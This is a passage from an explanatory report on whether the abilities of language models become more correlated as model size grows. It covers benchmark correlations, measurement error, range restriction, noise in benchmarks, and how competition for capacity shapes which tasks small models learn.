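| Language understanding and problem solving | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Language understanding and domain knowledge | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Problem solving and domain knowledge | 0.990 | 0.996 |

All three correlations rise, but by less than 0.01 on average, and a small change in one model's scores could remove the difference. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), an analysis of 133 benchmarks, warns that nearly any two benchmarks will correlate when the sample is a handful of leading models with similar capabilities. Even two unrelated tests will put three models in the same order by chance one time in six.

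The researchers also plotted the three abilities for Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that they improved at nearly the same rate. This probably reflects the shared questions too. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) compared abilities that differ more, in models with 135 million parameters or more. Scores for factual knowledge stored in the model rose about twice as fast with the logarithm of size as scores for linguistic competence (slopes of 0.059 and 0.029).

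In the same study, size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge and about 50% of the variance in linguistic competence, so their correlations with size were 0.90 and about 0.71. Size alone would produce a correlation of about 0.64 between the two abilities, even though one improves twice as fast as the other.

### Legal reasoning and rationality

In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models score higher on separate abilities but the abilities do not become more connected. They gave six models 1,000 questions from the US bar examination, covering seven areas of law, and 240 items from psychological tests of rationality. One of these tests checks whether a model wrongly judges two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

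The correlation between law and rationality, calculated separately for each model, ranged from −0.11 for Llama to 0.29 for GPT-3.5. It was 0.22 for Mistral, the smallest model, and 0.14 for GPT-4, the largest. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and they did not rise with model size.

Unlike the correlations in the Korean studies, these are calculated within one model, so they cannot show whether models that are good at law also tend to be good at rationality. The published p-values imply that each correlation rests on seven pairs of scores, probably one for each area of law, but Alsagheer and colleagues do not explain which rationality score is paired with contract law, for example.

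Their table of averages allows the more usual comparison across models. GPT-4 averaged 64.6 in law and 61.3 in rationality, while Mistral averaged 36.5 and 31.8. The correlation between the two averages is about 0.83 across all six models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.98, so this does not establish strong agreement, but the data give little support to the claim that the two abilities are disconnected. Because there is only one model at each size, the data also cannot show whether agreement between models changes as size increases.

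### Clusters of benchmarks

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, used more models and many more tests. Their main analysis covers 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They left out larger ones at first because size would otherwise dominate the rankings. A shorter analysis covers 30 models with 10 to 20 billion parameters.

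In each size group, they calculated the rank correlation r between every two benchmarks and turned it into a distance:

d = √(2(1 − r))

Benchmarks that rank the models identically are at distance 0, unrelated ones at about 1.41, and those with exactly opposite rankings at 2. A clustering algorithm then grouped benchmarks that were close together.

Zan and colleagues conclude that performance "tends to converge" with size because the largest cluster had 24 benchmarks for the smaller models and 34 for the larger ones. However, they describe their collection as 37 benchmarks and then report 52 for the larger models. If both totals are right, the largest cluster contains 65% of the benchmarks for each group of models (24 of 37 and 34 of 52), and there is no convergence by this measure. But 52 is also the number of smaller models, so it could be a mistake. If the total should be 37 for both groups,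 the share rises from 65% to 92%.

Tests of applying knowledge fell into separate clusters among the smaller models but clustered together among the larger ones, while tests of reading and understanding did the reverse. Some abilities may therefore become more closely related as models grow while others become less so, which a single average correlation would not show.

Some benchmarks were also strongly correlated among the smaller models. Two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, had a rank correlation of 0.86, and two programming tests had one of 0.78. Five of the six examination benchmarks correlated with one another above 0.7. Other pairs correlated much less, even when their labels suggested the same skill. SIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, had a correlation of only 0.06 with PIQA, which tests common sense about physical ones. This group includes models of up to 10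 billion parameters, so these results do not contradict the Korean findings for models under 3 billion. They do show that the choice of tests can matter at least as much as the choice of size bracket.

Another multilingual comparison, *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (2025), found no simple rise in correlation with model size. The paper compared models' scores on Luxembourgish language exams with the quality of their Luxembourgish writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two generally had a strong positive correlation among both small and large models. But when large models wrote news headlines, exam scores correlated only weakly with how well the headline fitted the article, and not at all with grammar and spelling.

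### The English leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard seems well suited to checking the Korean result because it has thousands of models with public parameter counts. Most analyses of it pool models of all sizes or correct for size across the whole range. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, come closer to directly comparing small models with large ones. They analysed 4,576 models on the leaderboard's six benchmarks and repeated the analysis on seven subsets, some defined by size.

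The rank correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro was 0.96 in the full sample and ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 in the subsets. It was lowest, at 0.88, for models with at least 30 billion parameters. The two benchmarks still rank those models in nearly the same order, and the lower correlation could come from a narrower spread of scores, but there is no sign that the two agree more closely for the largest models.

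To summarise all six benchmarks at once, Sha and Zhao use effective dimensionality:

ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₆²)

Here each λ is one principal component's share of the variance. ED ranges from 1, when one component accounts for all the variance, to 6, when all six are equal. It was 1.7 for the full sample and ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across the subsets. If the five smaller components are assumed to be equal, the first component accounts for 82% of the variance at an ED of 1.49 and 66% at 2.20. The choice of models therefore makes a moderate difference to overall agreement.

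The choice of models can make a much larger difference to the correlation between a single pair of tasks. Across the full sample, scores on MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) had a rank correlation of 0.50. In a selected subset of 188 models, it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao call this a case of Simpson's paradox, where a relation within a group reverses when groups are pooled, and they identify model size as the cause. They also caution that such negative correlations are specific to the models chosen. Similarly, the negative correlation among small models on the Korean leaderboard could reflect which small models people submitted.

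### Groups based on strength instead of size

Some researchers split models by score or by type, which gives only indirect evidence about size. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took models that process images as well as text and compared the 50 best and 50 worst on MMBench, a benchmark that tests many visual skills, such as reading text in pictures and recognising celebrities. Scores on most pairs of skills correlated above 0.6 among the worst 50 models, and the correlations were noticeably lower among the best 50.

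Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models lack basic abilities that every skill depends on, so improving these raises all the scores together, whereas strong models already have the basics and differ in more specialised ways. This is almost the reverse of the capacity explanation for the Korean results. Both findings could be true if correlations rise among very small models and fall again among strong ones. But weak models are not necessarily small, and the spread of scores within each group also affects the correlations.

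*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compared how models ranked on individual financial skills with how they ranked overall. In corporate finance, the average rank correlation was 0.84 for commercial models and 0.70 for open-source ones, and in personal finance it was 0.80 and 0.64. Commercial models may well be larger on average, but they also differ from open-source models in training data and tuning.

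### Why direct evidence is scarce

A controlled model family, in which a developer trains several sizes on the same data, removes many of these differences and works well for showing how fast each task improves. But a typical family has only one model at each size, so it can't show how tasks correlate within a size. Comparing those correlations across sizes would require many models at each size, trained on different data or with different methods.

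Detecting a change in correlation between small and large models requires many models. If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.3 among small models and 0.7 among large ones, researchers would need about 54 independent models in each size bracket, or 108 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The English leaderboard has thousands of entries, but many share a base model, so a convincing test would have to group them by base model before comparing the brackets.

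## Could measurement error make small models look uneven?

Measurement error can make abilities look unrelated in small models even when they are closely related. Scores near chance level are mostly luck, and luck on one test doesn't carry over to another. As models grow and their scores spread out, luck matters less, so correlations can rise even if the relationship between the abilities hasn't changed. This could explain weak correlations among small models, but random error can't produce reliably negative ones like those reported on the Korean leaderboard.

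### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose each model has a true score on a test, which is the average it would get over a very large number of similar questions. Its actual score is the true score plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in actual scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the errors on two tests are independent, they don't make the two sets of scores move together or in opposite directions. They do increase the spread of scores on each test. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the spread on both tests, so the errors increase only the bottom of the fraction. The result is a formula that Spearman published in 1904:

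observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

This weakening is called attenuation. On a test with 1,000 four-option questions, a model that guesses every answer will average 25%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. For two such tests, the table compares a group of small models near chance level with a group of large models that average 60%. The true correlation is 0.9 in both groups.

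| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25% | 60% |
| Standard deviation of true scores | 1 point | 10 points |
| Standard deviation of errors | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Reliability | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Observed correlation | 0.31 | 0.88 |

With ten such tests, the first principal component would explain about 38% of the variance among the small models and 89% among the large ones. A researcher could easily conclude that a general factor emerges as models grow.

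The errors are about equally large in both groups, but reliability is lower for the small models because their true scores are so close together. Reliability therefore depends on both the test and the group of models taking it, and a test that works well for large models can be almost useless for small ones. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that a test's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. For the small models that limit is 0.59, even if the other measure is perfect.

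Longer tests help. If a test has reliability ρ, a test K times as long has reliability

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the reliability for the small models would rise from 0.35 to 0.84, and the observed correlation from 0.31 to 0.76.

Researchers can also correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This works badly when the reliabilities are low, because they are estimates, and dividing by an estimate close to zero can give an enormous result. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the correction to two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn. In 70 of 100 image classes it gave impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using the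 upper ends of their confidence intervals in place of the estimates. Models near chance level need the correction most, but their low reliabilities also make it least dependable for them.

### Narrow ranges of ability

Correlations also fall when a group of models covers a narrow range of ability, even if the tests are perfectly reliable. This is called range restriction. Suppose researchers keep only models whose scores on one test fall within a certain range. If r is the correlation in the full group, the correlation in the narrower group is

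ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here u is the standard deviation of scores on that test in the narrower group, divided by the standard deviation in the full group. The formula assumes that the scores follow a straight line with equal scatter along it. If the correlation in the full group is 0.8 and u is 0.5, the correlation in the narrower group is 0.55.

The five example models used earlier to explain correlation show the same effect. The correlation between their two tests is 0.95 across all five models but only 0.72 across the three weakest. However, the formula predicts 0.88 for those three. The three strongest cover an equally wide range on the first test and have a correlation of 0.97. Only models B and C swap places between the tests, and both are among the three weakest. In very small groups, the choice of models can matter more than the range they cover.

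### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that most models score near chance, as in the example above. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that most models score near the maximum. Suppose a group of models averages 97% on 1,000 questions and their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The measurement error is about 0.54 points, slightly larger than the spread in true scores. Reliability is therefore 0.46, so a true correlation of 0.9 between two such tests would appear as about 0.42.

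Bad questions make ceiling effects worse. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked model errors by hand and found that, on most of the original benchmarks, the majority came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. Score differences between the top models on such a test may mainly reflect which models happen to match the faulty key.

More questions don't always solve the problem, because they also need to be of the right difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 benchmarks and looked for gaps. They prove that if a model improves only at difficulties the benchmark doesn't cover, no number of repeated runs can reliably detect the improvement. A test with no questions easy enough for small models has such a gap, so two small models could differ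 greatly on easier questions and still get the same score.

### How noisy are benchmarks for small models?

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how well 30 benchmarks separate models of similar size or training compute. They define "signal" as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. "Noise" is how much one model's score varies between copies saved near the end of its training, also divided by its average. This error differs from the one in the example above because the questions stay the same and the model changes slightly. Among the last 30 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, scores on ARC-Challenge (school science) varied by 1.7 percentage points.

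To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio matters in practice, they used models that other researchers had trained on 25 different collections of text, at several sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they checked how often two collections ranked in the same order by the small models' scores as by the largest models' scores. Benchmarks with a higher ratio gave more consistent rankings (a correlation of 0.79), while signal or noise alone predicted consistency poorly.

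Mathematics benchmarks show a clear floor effect. Small models differ consistently, but they answer too few questions correctly for ordinary scores to show it. When Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict the order of the 1-billion-parameter models, the predictions were right for 51% of pairs on Minerva MATH (competition problems) and 46% on GSM8K (school mathematics), about as good as tossing a coin. Agreement rose to 90% and 77% respectively when they replaced the percentage of correct answers with a measure based on the probability that a model gives to the text of the correct answer.

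For larger models, the ratio does not always improve with size. The table shows the ratio for models in the open OLMo 2 family. Signal was measured across at least eight models with similar training compute.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
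| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Minerva MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

Even if eight models were equally good, random noise would put the best and worst about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average. The ratios for Minerva MATH and MBPP at 1.5 billion parameters are below that, so they give no evidence of real differences. Measurement error could therefore make correlations involving mathematics and programming rise between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It would make correlations involving HellaSwag and SIQA fall, because those benchmarks separate the smallest of these models best.

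The number of questions is also a poor guide to a benchmark's quality. In the experiments by Heineman and colleagues, 1,000 questions from ARC-Easy gave more consistent rankings than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long. A set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model was noisier than 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

### What happens when every model gets the same preparation?

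Models also differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular benchmark. One may have been trained on thousands of similar questions and another on almost none. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference for 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on each benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

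They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The five example models form ten pairs, and the benchmarks disagree only on B and C, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Tau is usually lower than the Pearson or Spearman correlation for the same data.

Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks typically agreed on 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first version of the study (2025), which used fixed training settings instead of choosing the best of three learning rates, reported an improvement for 95% of pairs.

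Sampling error explains little of the original disagreement. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, the average tau before fine-tuning was 0.51, almost the same as for all 24. Counting two models as tied when their scores did not differ significantly raised the average tau only from 0.52 to 0.58. But both checks combine models of all sizes, whose scores vary widely, so sampling error could still matter more among small models.

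Zhang and colleagues also calculated agreement separately for each size group with at least five models. The model counts for each group below are based on the sizes in the models' names.

| Parameters | Models | Tau before fine-tuning | Tau after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 12 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 11 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 5 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
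| 7 to 8 billion | 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 5 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

These results are the reverse of the Korean ones. Before fine-tuning, agreement was highest among models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and lowest among those with 9 to 10 billion. Range restriction is a likely reason. The smallest group runs from 70 million to 774 million parameters, an elevenfold difference, while the models in the top group are all nominally the same size. The 1 to 2 billion group covers less than a twofold range of sizes, but it mixes old models trained on little text, such as GPT-2, with much newer ones. The figures for five models are also very uncertain, so although they show that the Korean pattern is not universal, they don't show that agreement declines with size.

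Unequal preparation can't explain all of the improvement. The eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had the same training text, yet their average tau rose from 0.25 before fine-tuning to 0.88 afterwards. The initial 0.25 is low because one would expect most tests to rank these models by size. A floor effect is a plausible explanation. If many of the models scored near chance on the original tests, their order was largely luck, and fine-tuning on each task raised their scores enough for size to affect the order.

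These experiments do not refute the idea that small models lack the capacity to learn many different skills, because each fine-tuned copy had to do well on only one of the 24 benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also favoured small models. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than 20% of the models did not improve on them after fine-tuning, and most of those models had fewer than 500 million parameters.

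### Can measurement error explain the Korean results?

Random error could explain why some correlations on the Korean leaderboard were low among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The table estimates how much the limited number of questions alone could lower the correlations. It assumes that every model scores near a chance level of 25%, that true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on every test, and that each test's true correlation with Ko-MMLU is 0.9. Under these assumptions, Ko-MMLU, which has 14,000 questions, would have a reliability of 0.88.

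| Test | Questions | Reliability | Observed correlation with Ko-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko-TruthfulQA | 800 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Ko-CommonGen v2 | 800 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Ko-ARC | 1,100 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Ko-HellaSwag | 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

If short tests caused the unevenness, Ko-ARC should deviate almost as much as Ko-TruthfulQA and Ko-CommonGen v2, but Park and colleagues do not list it among the tests that deviate in the bracket of smallest models.

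The negative correlations are harder to explain, since independent errors only pull a correlation towards zero. A small sample can still produce a negative correlation by chance. With 50 independent models and no true relation, the observed correlation would fall between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of samples. The negative correlations also all involve the same two tests, so a few unusual models could affect several of them at once. Random error could therefore explain them if the smallest bracket had few independent models, but not if it had hundreds.

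A narrow range of sizes doesn't explain the pattern either, since the top bracket has the smallest ratio of largest to smallest model but the highest correlations. But the range of scores matters more, and small models may have scored within a narrow band. Park and colleagues found that the best models under 3 billion parameters were far behind the best in the other two brackets, and Park and Kim found that the best small models hardly improved over eleven months. Neither paper gives the spread of scores in each bracket. A narrow spread would weaken the correlations, but it would not normally reverse them.

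The correlation can turn negative if models are selected by their average score across several tests. Suppose developers submit a small model only when its average is high enough. A submitted model that is weak on Ko-TruthfulQA must then be stronger on other tests to reach that average. This could create a negative correlation among submitted models even if the abilities were unrelated among all small models. Nobody has checked whether this happened on the Korean leaderboard.

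Systematic errors could also reverse a correlation. Zhang and colleagues left out one benchmark, PAWS, because its ranking of models correlated negatively with those of nearly all the others. They blamed the unusual wording of its prompts in the testing software. Li and Ni found that prompts can greatly affect some comparisons between small models. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B when the prompt contained no solved examples, but 16.6 points above it with two. Llama's score dropped when the examples were added, but the drop disappeared when they were presented as earlier turns in a chat, so the change came largely from the format. A format that suits some small models but not others could therefore make one benchmark rank models differently from the rest, and adding more questions in the same format would not help.

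Ko-TruthfulQA may also measure something different from the other benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analysed the English leaderboard and found that much of the variation in TruthfulQA scores was unrelated to the factor shared by the other benchmarks. The paper suggests that TruthfulQA measures resistance to common biases more than general cognitive ability. Some of the unrelated variation could be noise, but the English result makes it less likely that Ko-TruthfulQA's unusual behaviour is specific to Korean.

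To test for random error, the leaderboard's operators could split each test's questions into two random halves and correlate the scores on the two halves among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. If the scores on the two halves of Ko-TruthfulQA were barely correlated, the test's correlations with other tests would mean little. If they were strongly correlated, and the full test still correlated negatively with Ko-MMLU across many independent models, random error could not explain the negative correlation. The operators would then need to repeat the tests with different prompts to see whether the format was responsible.

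## Why does a small model learn some tasks and not others?

Small models tend to learn the tasks that are common and simple in their training data and miss the rare or complicated ones, because the tasks compete for limited capacity. Small models trained on the same data should therefore miss the same tasks. If scores on different tasks are weakly or negatively correlated across small models, the models must also differ in some other way, most likely in their training data or tuning.

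### Which tasks fit into a small model?

More training text improves a small model, but the scaling law described earlier implies a limit. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, a model with 1 billion parameters would still have a loss of 2.04 after unlimited training text. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches 1.94 with 1.4 trillion tokens. If the law holds that far, the larger model has learned something that the smaller one could not learn from any amount of text.

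In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study this question, beginning with a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. Each task has features, which are separate pieces of information the network needs for its answers, and no feature is useful for more than one task. A feature's strength is how much learning it reduces the task's error. The network has a shared layer of width N, which has room for N features.

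In this setting, the best possible network keeps the N features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Each missing feature adds its strength to the error on its task, and the overall loss weights each task by its frequency. The loss is therefore the sum of the missing features' utilities, so it is smallest when the network leaves out the features with the lowest utility.

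Suppose that tasks A, B and C make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the training examples, and that each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their utilities are:

| Task | Frequency | First feature | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.044 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

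A network of width 5 keeps the five features with the highest utilities: three from A, two from B and none from C. C's first feature ranks sixth in utility, so a network needs width 6 to include it. C's second feature is included only at width 13, when the network already has seven features for A and four for B. The next table shows how much of the original error remains on each task.

| Width | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
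|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 100% | 100% | 61 points |
| 5 | 17% | 24% | 100% | 83 points |
| 6 | 17% | 24% | 39% | 22 points |
| 13 | 8% | 13% | 24% | 16 points |

The gap is widest at width 5, just before C's first feature fits. As a model grows, its profile can therefore become less even before it becomes more even.

The small network is capable of learning task C. A network of width 5 trained only on C would remove 89% of the error, but in the mixture A and B use all of its capacity. Changing the data can have the same effect as enlarging the network. If C made up 7% of the examples and A 68%, C's first feature would have a utility of 0.070 and would replace B's second feature at width 5.

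Huang and colleagues ran simulations with 32 tasks, and the errors closely matched the rule's predictions. Training for ten times as long did not help the networks learn the tasks that didn't fit. A task's complexity mattered as well as its frequency. A complicated task spreads its strength over many features, so some of those features can have a lower utility than the main features of a rarer but simpler task. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that, in another artificial setting, networks close to their capacity learned the less ambiguous patterns first, because those take less room to store.

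Real language models probably blur features instead of dropping them completely. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. In strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but the overlaps blur them all. Four families of open language models fitted this description. In the paper's simulations, frequent features still tended to have stronger representations than rare ones, so a small model may have a blurred version of a rare skill instead of lacking it.

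### How small models forget rare tasks

The utility rule describes the best result that training can reach, but not how a network gets there. A language model learns from one batch of text at a time. For each batch, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that batch, and makes a small change in that direction. If a rare task appears in one batch and then not for another hundred, the changes made for other text can undo what the model learned about the task, an effect called gradient interference.

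Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a single neuron that two tasks share. An angle θ describes the neuron's state. At 0 degrees it serves only the common task, and at 90 degrees only the rare one. An example of the rare task increases the angle slightly, and each example of the common task then shrinks it. After G common examples, a small starting angle θ₀ has become about

θ = (1 − 2η)^G × θ₀

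Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. With η = 0.01, about 82% of the angle remains after 10 common examples, but only 13% after 100. With a second neuron, each task can have its own, and the common examples no longer undo progress on the rare task.

Larger networks also have less interference because they learn the common tasks more completely. Once little error remains on those tasks, their gradients become weak and disturb the rest of the network less. A rare feature can then stay if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature it would replace. In the earlier example, C's first feature (utility 0.050) can't replace B's second (0.063) at width 5. At width 6, the feature it would replace is A's fourth (0.044), so it stays.

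To test whether forgetting matters, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving.

### A test with real language models

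Huang and colleagues then trained language models using the open OLMo design in five sizes, labelled 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters (the exact counts run from 7 million to 4.7 billion). They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of an artificial task.

Each task used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example was two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the addition task, the answer was the token for the last two digits of their sum. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs appeared in training and the other half only in the test, so a model could not pass by memorising answers.

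The researchers varied the frequency from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a training run of about 50,000 batches contained around 5,000 examples, an average of one per training pair.

Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models did, and they answered both new and previously seen pairs correctly. Addition was harder, because only the larger models learned to add new pairs, and only when examples were frequent.

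Overall loss predicted performance on the inserted task well only when the task was common enough. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task, regardless of size. With one example per batch, larger models did better on the task at the same overall loss, and the smaller models stopped improving one after another. The earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities may therefore not hold for rare tasks, even when the training data are the same.

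The spacing of examples also mattered. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches led to a higher task loss than inserting one in every batch, but shorter gaps made almost no difference.

Huang and colleagues took the neurons most involved in the comparison task and found the direction of change that would most improve performance on it. They then used cosine similarity to compare this direction with the gradients from actual batches. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

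| Model | Gradient from ordinary text | Gradient from whole batches containing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.10 ± 0.09 | fluctuated widely |
| 300 million | not given | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text had almost no effect along the task's direction. In the 20-million-parameter model, the effect was larger and varied greatly between batches, but its average was positive, so ordinary text did not consistently push against the task. The evidence for interference is the variation between batches, and some of that variation arises because random directions overlap more in a narrow network.

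Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models or ones trained for much longer than usual, and that other task frequencies might give different results. In the language models, they varied only task frequency because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They present competition as one of several reasons why larger models do better. They trained all five model sizes with the same learning-rate schedule, which could exaggerate the small models' disadvantage if those models needed different settings.

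### Facts depend heavily on size

Facts are a good example of competition for capacity. A model can't deduce the year a small museum opened, so it has to store that year, and most facts like this appear rarely in the training text.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula for quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

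quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)))

P is the parameter count in billions. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for the topic's frequency in the training data. The formula explains 60% of the variance, and it predicts these scores:

| Model size | Topic with 1 million works | Topic with 100 works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
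| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Doubling a model's size makes up for roughly a tenfold drop in a topic's frequency. The larger model is better on both the common and the rare topic, but the gap between them is twice as wide as the smaller model's. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

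Small models also recalled mainly famous papers. The references that Llama 3.1 got right had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. These results fit the utility rule, but they are observational. Smith and colleagues could not see the training data, and newer or larger models may also have had better data.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on facts at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variance. The fit is this close partly because Li removed any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong.

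Li also argues that developers keep fitting more reasoning ability into small models, but not more facts. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models had hardly more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. The estimated improvement per month was a tenth of that expected from the general trend in capability, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trend comes from other research, so Li did not compare reasoning and factual knowledge directly.

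If Li is right, models of the same size released at different times should have similar factual knowledge but very different reasoning ability. Knowledge and reasoning would then correlate weakly among models of similar size, even if both rise steadily with size.

### Do language, knowledge and programming grow at different rates?

*Towards Fundamental Language Models* seems to support the same distinction. Its slopes correspond to gains of about 14 percentage points in factual knowledge and 7 in linguistic competence for every tenfold increase in model size. These are averages, though, and the results differ widely between tests.

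Grammar scores rose only slightly with model size, from 79% for the smallest model (135 million parameters) to 83% for the largest (33 billion). Scores on tests of sentence meaning, which also count as linguistic competence, improved much more. In the Qwen2.5 family, they rose by 25 points between 0.5 and 33 billion parameters, slightly more than the 23-point rise in factual knowledge. Three of the four scores in the factual average come from TruthfulQA, which may not mainly measure stored facts. The study therefore gives good evidence that abilities grow at different rates, but weaker evidence that the difference is between factual knowledge and language.

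*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* is a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. Within each budget, a larger model had to train on less text. The best model size was larger for knowledge questions than for programming.

The training data could have caused this, because it contained about three times as much knowledge-rich text as code. Experiments at the smallest budget therefore used different proportions. Giving either skill a larger share of the data raised the best model size for that skill, but with equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than programming. The best sizes matched only when the data contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge-rich text.

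The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. This agrees with the benchmark-specific slopes in *AI Cartography*, where academic knowledge gained the most from model size beyond what the general factor explained. However, programming is only a stand-in for reasoning here, and nobody has repeated the test of data proportions at larger budgets.

### What does specialising cost a small model?

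Developers often fine-tune small models for one purpose. If the new training data contain none of the old tasks, nothing stops new gradients from overwriting what the model learned about them. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model improved at Verilog, but its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge fell.

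The researchers almost eliminated this forgetting with a form of replay. Before fine-tuning, they had the model generate text that resembled its original training data. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes in its predictions on that text.

Replay works less well when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. They trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which nearly filled its capacity. Fine-tuning could then improve its Spanish only by making its English worse, even with replay. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English.

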